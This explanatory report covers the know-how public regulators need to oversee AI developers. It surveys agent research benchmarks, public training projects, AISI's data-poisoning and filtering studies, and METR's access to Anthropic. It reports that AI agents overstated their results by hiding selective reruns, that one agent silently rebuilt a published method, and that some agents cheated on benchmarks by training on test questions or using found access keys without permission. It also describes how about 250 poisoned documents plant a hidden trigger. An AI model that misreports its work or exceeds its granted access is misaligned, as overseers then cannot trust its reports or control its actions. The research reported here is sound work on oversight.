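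OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It has not made the details public.

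Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still writing its internal policies during it. They say Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they then stood, and that METR's trust depended on close communication.

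The other two cases are different. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' written reasoning readable enough for people to monitor. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, kept his managers informed and believed that senior leaders supported the work. Wang says she had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes, and that her case did not involve an outside evaluator.

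All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's models to the press. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI rejects this claim. Both sides have an interest in their own version, and outsiders cannot tell which is right without the messages and the policies in force at the time. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, Korbak's case raises a problem for evaluators, because METR needed him to explain what had happened inside the company and his employer decided how much he could explain.

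The letter warns that the dismissals have made other employees afraid to speak. It also asks OpenAI to honour Sam Altman's public commitment of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The warning comes from people with a grievance, but it is plausible. An engineer who is unsure what they may disclose can stay safe by answering only the question asked, as the builders of TEA lasers often did with visitors.

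## Whether AI agents can supply the missing know-how

A regulator that cannot hire enough engineers might rent an AI agent, a language model that can write and run programs, read the results and keep working for days. To replace a training specialist, the agent would need to follow a published recipe, fill in what it omits, and judge whether the result is sound. Agents are already fairly good at following recipes, but their judgment is much less reliable.

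### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI set agents a harder task than most regulators would. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how it asked them to invent a post-training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch chose it because the first two models it tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour, and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. Epoch measured success as

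share of the human gain = (agent's score − baseline score) ÷ (SDPO's score − baseline score).

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human gain. But its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

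Both agents' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which can make a useless method look good. For example, if a method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Epoch's researchers found the problem by checking the work themselves, which a regulator without specialists could not easily do.

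Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method, gave up after several bad results, and presented a different change that contributed little. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the models matched the original result, so Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. This is only one method, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent with a paper can reproduce what the paper describes.

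### Answering open research questions

Much research has no single score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that it could not look up the answers. One question, from a team that included researchers at Britain's AISI, was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other, from a University of Toronto team, was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given an unfamiliar kind of data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for its own model calls, separate credit for GPUs, and full internet access. Members of the original teams then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

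The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that kept crashing. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human authors, but dropped them after weak tests. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the Toronto question, the agent discarded six approaches within fourteen hours and then argued that no approach of this kind could work, a conclusion the Toronto reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the Toronto question with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent all its money in just over two days and made most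 of the same mistakes.

Unlike Epoch's agents, these agents reported their failures honestly. This may be because a paper can present a negative result, whereas Epoch's task rewarded only a higher score.

Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. The project's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They published the reviews, and the full logs for one of the questions, so other experts can check whether the verdict was fair.

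### Carrying out a recipe

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests work closer to what a regulator's staff might ask an agent to do. The agent receives a small base model, a benchmark and ten hours on one H100 chip, and must post-train the model to score as high as possible on that benchmark. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the versions that the models' developers had post-trained.

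Newer agents have come much closer. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) gives scores for agents that post-trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B base model. These scores are not directly comparable with the March averages, which cover more than one base model.

| Who did the post-training | Average of seven tests | Using software functions | Open-ended chat | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 21.1 |
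| Kimi K3 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 28.5 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 47.0 | 37.2 | 51.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5 | 93.5 | 13.6 | 75.0 |
| Alibaba | 44.8 | 84.0 | 49.2 | 82.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79 per cent of the gap between the base model and Alibaba's version. This slightly overstates the agents' ability, because they could prepare for one test at a time, while Alibaba's model had to do well on all of them. Results also varied widely by task and agent. Sol beat Alibaba at using software functions but did badly on chat, where a program can't easily check the answer, and Kimi K3 did not improve the model's use of functions.

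Some agents in the March study cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. A regulator relying on such agents would need someone who could spot this.

Other researchers have raised scores on the benchmark by giving agents more structure. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes one system that sets out planning, data preparation, training and evaluation as explicit steps. If such systems work well outside benchmarks, an experienced engineer could write down a good procedure once and many agencies could use it.

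*PaperBench* (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce AI papers from scratch. The best agent scored 21 per cent when the benchmark came out in April 2025, too long ago to tell us much about current models. More recently, Kirgis and colleagues noted that agents reproduce published research far better than they could two years ago. Scores on the benchmark need careful reading, because a cheaper version, used in *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), checks the agent's code without running it. An agent could do well on that version without reproducing any results. PaperBench's creators also thank the papers' authors for clarifying their methods and sharing extra material, so even writing the marking scheme took more than the published papers.

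The largest example of agents doing this work is a company's demonstration, not a controlled test. Yang (2026) reports in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*, published on the Chinese technology site DoNews, that the start-up Mirendil had one researcher pretrain a coding model with the help of agents. The project took three and a half months and less than $10 million of computing. The agents did over 99 per cent of the coding, experiments and debugging, while the researcher set the direction, checked the results and stepped in at important points. The model ranked second, behind Kimi K3 and ahead of several well-known open models, at predicting code from seven repositories it had not trained on.

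One person is far fewer than the core team of 25 that OpenAI needed for GPT-3. But Mirendil chose the test, the model has not yet had any post-training, and the result depended on a researcher who knew what to check. The $10 million computing budget would also be more than many public bodies could afford. CAISI receives about that much in a year.

### Finding what a recipe leaves out

When ByteDance's DAPO team fell short of DeepSeek's score, it had to find the missing details by experiment. None of these tests measures quite that skill, but *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a similar one. It gave agents eight unpublished problems, such as choosing pretraining data or fine-tuning a model. The agent under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a second agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. At least two human experts attempted each problem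 under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments, and *TasteVal* compared the agents with the best human attempt.

They calculated

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed ÷ GPU-hours the agent needed,

with both reaching the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3. If an expert needed 40 GPU-hours to reach a score, it would need about 17. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the lower end is slightly better than the expert, and Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months relative to the experts', so the recent progress has mainly been in getting to a good result with fewer experiments.

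Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs in which 18 AI models raced against a human record for training a small language model. Fable 5 closed 81.7 per cent of the gap to the record, and Kimi K3 closed up to 52.2 per cent.

These results suggest that agents could recover many omitted details when a quick experiment can show whether they are getting closer. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems for their fast feedback, and each run used at most 40 GPU-hours. ByteDance's work used much more compute, and Khatri and colleagues found that the choice that looks best in a short run can turn out worse than another in a long one. So an agent that is good at short experiments may still pick the wrong recipe for a large model.

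### Judging whether a result is sound

Regulators need this ability most. AI reviewers read the drafts written by Kirgis and colleagues' agents and found many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. But they mixed serious faults with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, but both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether it would have recognised a good one.

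METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task close to a regulator's work. Its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result at Epoch AI. None of six recent models, including the two that lead Epoch's benchmark index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on its own work tasks.

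Agents can still help with narrower checks. Jaffe and Sherburn had an agent read every transcript and log for signs of cheating, then confirmed by hand whatever it flagged. A regulator could similarly use an agent to search a company's training records and have a specialist decide which findings matter. A small team could then examine far more material, but the regulator would still need specialists.

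### Who gains most from agents

Anyone can rent most of these agents, and anyone can download Kimi K3, which did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 at post-training Qwen3-4B. A regulator could run Kimi K3 on its own machines and would not have to trust an agent made by a company it oversees. For older methods and small models, access to these agents should narrow the gap in general know-how, probably faster than hiring can.

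Agents do less to overcome a shortage of chips than a shortage of know-how. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, thinks complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because it needs so many resources. If agents make engineers less scarce, what an organisation can do may depend even more on its computing power.

Leading developers also get the best agents first, because they can use models they have not released. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI gave Sol a short prompt, and Sol chose the training configurations and chips and ran the post-training of a smaller model, Luna. An OpenAI employee later qualified the account of how much Sol had worked out for itself, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all three GPT-5.6 models below the company's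 "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Even so, the example shows a developer using an agent to save its staff time.

A better agent can help a skilled person work much faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small randomised trial in which people tried to make a fine-tuning program run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

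Developers can also weaken the agents they sell. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have lowered its score in Epoch's test. There are good safety reasons for such a limit, but it would leave a regulator with a weaker tool than Anthropic's own researchers have, in the area where the regulator knows least.

The best evidence on how much agents help a leading developer comes from METR's study of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the study's main finding, which is that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. If new methods are also appearing faster, outsiders could be missing more of them at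 any given time, even if they learn each one sooner.

Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate. Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", and the redactions cover most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Agents are therefore creating know-how that developers have a strong commercial reason to keep secret, which is how a structural gap would arise. But METR saw the evidence, so developers can keep such know-how from competitors and still show it to a regulator. Even with that access, METR was very unsure how to interpret the evidence, and so were Anthropic's own researchers.

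## What public bodies have done with open models and recipes

Two Swiss universities have trained a language model with 70 billion parameters, British government researchers have helped to train smaller ones for experiments, and an American agency has run Chinese models itself to test them. These projects are the most direct evidence on whether published know-how reaches public bodies. They suggest that public bodies can gain general skill, but none of these organisations enforces AI law, and an organisation learns very little about other developers' models by training its own.

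### Apertus, a public model from Switzerland

EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, and released it in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens each, using up to 4,096 GPUs. By the formula *C* = 6*ND*, training the larger model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, twenty times as many as GPT-3 and six times as many as the larger Olmo 3.

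Cottier doubted that any university had built a GPT-3-like model on its own by 2022. Three years later, these two universities had gone well beyond that. Their core team had 17 people, fewer than OpenAI's for GPT-3, though about 70 others contributed.

The Apertus team borrowed heavily from published work. Its training program extends free software from Nvidia, its tokeniser (which splits text into tokens) comes from Mistral, and its multilingual text comes from the public dataset FineWeb-2. The team then tested changes one at a time in a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The standard recipe reached a loss of 2.037, where loss is the average of −log *p* and *p* is the probability the model gives the correct next token. A newer optimiser, the algorithm that decides how far to move each weight, lowered the loss to 2.002 on its own, and a different activation function, a formula applied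 inside the network, lowered it to 1.997 on its own. A drop of 0.04 means that *p* rises by about 4 per cent on average. With the successful changes combined, a model with 3 billion parameters matched the standard recipe's final loss after 30 to 40 per cent fewer tokens.

Ai2's openness allowed a stricter test. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained two Apertus-style models on the first 20,000 steps of the exact text sequence Ai2 had used for two Olmo 2 models. The smaller model reached Olmo's loss with 46 per cent fewer tokens, and the larger one with 30 per cent fewer. The test covers only the opening part of training, and the larger model was unstable at first with Olmo's settings. Still, it compares two recipes fairly on identical data, which nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could do with those companies' models.

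#### What the team learned from the full run

The full run went better than the team expected, with no major instability. The larger model's loss once became an invalid number, probably because a chip had failed, and the team resumed from a checkpoint. Late in the run they tried lower-precision arithmetic, which made training about 26 per cent faster, but after roughly 300 billion tokens the loss rose sharply, so they rolled back that part of the run.

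Lowering the learning rate at the end of training usually makes a model improve faster. It did so for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus but had little effect on the 70-billion-parameter model, for reasons that remain unexplained. The team suspects that the larger model's learning rate had been too low all along, but the project's tight schedule left no time to work out how the best rate changes with model size.

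A leading developer could investigate this with more trial runs, or correct it in its next model a few months later. A public team that trains one large model every year or two has far fewer chances to learn. But the team published its training curves and its doubts, so the next public project can build on both.

#### Evidence that a regulator could use

Apertus also gives regulators evidence about what developers can do to comply with the law. Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies not to collect their pages. Developers that respect these requests usually check them only when they collect the text. The Apertus team applied the requests in force in January 2025 to text collected in earlier years too.

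The team also changed the loss to stop the models reciting their training data:

loss = −(1 ÷ |*G*|) Σᵢ *G*ᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | preceding tokens).

*G*ᵢ is 0 for tokens that training ignores and 1 for the others, and |*G*| is the number of tokens it includes. Apertus's training ignored 2 per cent of tokens. These were selected by a calculation on the preceding 50 tokens, so training ignored the same ones each time a passage recurred. To recite a 200-token passage, the model would have to predict about four tokens it had never been trained to predict there, and a wrong prediction tends to cause errors in the text that follows. The team reports that this largely prevented word-for-word recall, even of passages that appeared 128 times in training, with little effect on the model's other abilities.

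If a company tells a regulator that such measures would ruin its model, the regulator can now cite Apertus as a counterexample. The company could correctly reply that Apertus is not a frontier model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the Apertus models, trained on text in 1,811 languages, are the strongest open models of their size on multilingual tests. But they handle only text, and their post-training consisted of fine-tuning and preference training, so the team got no practice with training agents or with the reinforcement learning that ByteDance and others had been working on since January.

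### American funding for Ai2

The United States has paid a non-profit institute, Ai2, to train models openly. In 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million for the Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI) project. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), Nvidia contributed $77 million of this, so about half the money is public. Ai2 leads the project, with partners at the universities of Washington, New Mexico, New Hampshire and Hawaiʻi at Hilo.

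OMAI's cluster of Nvidia B300 chips began operating in May 2026, as the core of the OLMo team was settling in at Microsoft. Public money for the machines had arrived after many of the people best able to use them had left. However, Iz Beltagy, a member of the original OLMo team, had returned to Ai2 as a research lead.

Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up 82 per cent of a training effort, or about 4.6 GPU-hours of trials for every GPU-hour in the final run. Companies normally keep the results of those trials to themselves, but Ai2 intends to publish them, which could be more useful to a regulator's staff than another finished model. OMAI's first results include Olmo Hybrid and Molmo 2, an image and video model. By Ai2's own measurements, Olmo Hybrid in some cases matched earlier models with about half the training data, and the 8-billion-parameter Molmo 2 beat the original 72-billion-parameter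 Molmo on several important tests.

The skill of training models stays with Ai2 and the universities, and the NSF does not acquire it by funding the work. To draw on it, a regulator would have to hire their researchers, send its own staff to work with them, or pay them for advice.

### Experiments by Britain's AI Security Institute

Researchers can answer some safety questions only if they control a model's pretraining data. AISI, the British institute, has taken part in two studies of such questions.

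Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its refusals. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a joint project with EleutherAI, researchers tested whether it works better to remove text about biological threats before pretraining, so that the model never learns the material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered, and then tried to put the missing knowledge back.

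The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' other abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was put in the prompt, for example through a search tool, so filtering helps most when an attacker does not already have the information. *Deep Ignorance* includes the prompts used to make a language model rewrite scientific documents as lectures and exam questions, so other researchers can repeat that step.

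The other study was about attackers who plant text in the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a project involving AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared.

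About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size. If the attacker had needed a fixed share of the text, the largest dataset would have required 43 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning. A regulator therefore couldn't judge the risk from the percentage of a company's data that came from untrusted websites alone, because even a tiny percentage of a very large dataset can contain several hundred documents.

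Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and a more harmful one might need more examples. The largest run also used only about a sixteenth of the computation used to train GPT-3, so the result may not hold for frontier models. Researchers can study the same problem at a larger scale with Apertus, whose builders added artificial passages to its training data for research on poisoning and memorisation.

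Neither study establishes that AISI could pretrain a model by itself. EleutherAI had been training and releasing language models for years before *Deep Ignorance*. The poisoning study had four lead authors, drawn from all three organisations, and one of them, Javier Rando, had also contributed to Apertus at ETH Zurich. The studies do show that government researchers can help design pretraining experiments and draw useful conclusions from them. That ability may matter more to a regulator than keeping thousands of chips running, which it can leave to a partner.

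### Testing DeepSeek's models

CAISI, the American testing centre, has used open weights more simply. In April 2026 it loaded the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro onto cloud servers and evaluated the model there. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 had performed roughly as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

| Test | Available to the public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
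|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | Shared with a few outsiders | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

To combine nine tests into one scale, CAISI adapted a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of varying difficulty. It assumes that

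*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that model *i* solves task *j*, θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the same function that turns score differences into probabilities in RLHF. CAISI then found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results. On its final scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 can solve a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore solve it about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

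V4 did much better on the public tests, possibly because DeepSeek had tuned it to them. But the private tests in the table were also harder, and hard tests separate strong models more clearly than easier ones such as GPQA-Diamond, where all three models scored close to the maximum. The results don't show how much of the difference comes from each cause.

CAISI is not neutral either, because its duties include representing American interests abroad. When it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, the Commerce Secretary announced that "American AI dominates", according to CAISI's site. In the V4 study, though, CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and it reported that V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Others can download V4 and repeat the public tests, but not PortBench.

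Because CAISI had the weights, it could test V4 without DeepSeek's permission, keep its private questions off DeepSeek's servers, choose the settings itself, and be sure that nobody would change the model partway through. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, on GPQA-Diamond, to check that a mistake in its own setup wasn't lowering V4's scores.

This work requires engineers who can run large models, careful testers and money for chips, but no skill in training models. It does not explain why V4 does badly on PortBench.

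### From research institutes to enforcing regulators

AISI and CAISI have no enforcement powers, and the Swiss universities and Ai2 are even further from being regulators. Their work shows that public money can pay for skill in training models, but not whether an agency with legal powers, such as the EU AI Office, can use that skill.

Companies may also be more guarded with an agency that has the legal power to fine them than with a research partner. Anthropic worked with AISI on the poisoning study, which examined models built for the experiment. It might be less forthcoming with a regulator investigating one of the company's products.

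### What general skill does not reveal

Suppose a regulator's staff repeat the poisoning study and learn that 250 documents can plant a hidden behaviour. If they then wanted to find out whether anyone had done this to a closed model, they would know what to look for, but they could not search the training data unless the developer let them.

METR's work with Anthropic shows how much private records can change an expert's opinion. METR is not a public body, so its case doesn't show how well a government would use such records. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it is 186 pages long and covers misaligned behaviour, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also wrote an internal version with material it left out of the public one.

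Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

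METR's staff were just as skilled before they read those examples, so the new information came from access. A regulator that read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, however many models its staff had trained. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal report to work from, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic also had the right to veto their review or remove parts of it but did neither, although METR made some small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

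Anthropic has since expanded METR's access, announcing on 15 October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six also received company computers and desks, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published on 5 November and drew on a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other internal data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Regulators need to be able to disagree with developers at this level of detail.

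Anthropic could still redact what METR published, and it did so in the study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers have to take METR's word for what that evidence means, whereas a regulator with the same access could act on it. But Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and no other developer has to do the same.

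### The SAFE AI Act and the question of expertise

A proposal in the US Congress would require AI companies to give the government such access. The sponsors of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November 2026. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. A full draft followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is open for comment and is not law.

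According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. The evaluators would therefore see powerful unreleased models that outsiders cannot download or query. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed too dangerous. CAISI would also gain the power to make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, which would bring it much closer to being a regulator.

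Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave testing to independent organisations. That might be quicker to set up, since organisations such as METR already exist, but much of what the evaluators learned would stay outside government. Under the SAFE AI Act, officials would gain experience with every model they tested. But they might also come to share a company's views after working in its offices for years, a familiar problem in other industries.

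Access is arguably of little use to regulators who can't interpret what they see, though the draft treats their difficulty mainly as one of access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that a proposed requirement to test models before release would have real force only once CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

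Earlier cases support this reply. Visitors to the laser laboratories often missed important details because they did not know what to ask. Similarly, an official who has never watched a training run go wrong could sit beside Anthropic's engineers for a year and hear mostly what they chose to explain. Jurkovic and colleagues could see what the withheld examples implied about Anthropic's monitoring because they already knew much about the subject.

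But the reply does not justify delaying access until the government has all the experts it needs. Ai2's logs and the Apertus training curves are good practice material, but they come from smaller models trained with older methods, and some skills can be learned only from frontier models' records. People who want to do that work are also more likely to join an agency that has the records. It would make more sense to start with a small group of experienced evaluators and let newer staff learn from them inside the companies.

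The bill's timetable would give CAISI some time to prepare. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. If the length of task that models can handle keeps doubling every 5.5 months, as in Mozilla's fit, it will grow almost tenfold in that time. CAISI could use the 18 months to hire people and have them train small models, repeat published experiments and look for known faults in open logs. If it waited until those measures took effect, its evaluators would have to learn the basics while deciding whether a company could release its newest model.

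Few people would be needed. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, and suggests that with so few, the government could test models faster and more independently than private firms could. A team of six at each company, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, would total 30 people, fewer than a third of AISI's technical staff. CAISI's current budget of about $10 million would provide roughly $333,000 per person, which would have to cover salary, computing and everything else the agency does. That is too little to compete with the companies for experienced staff, but Congress could provide enough for a very small fraction of the billions of dollars the companies spend on training.
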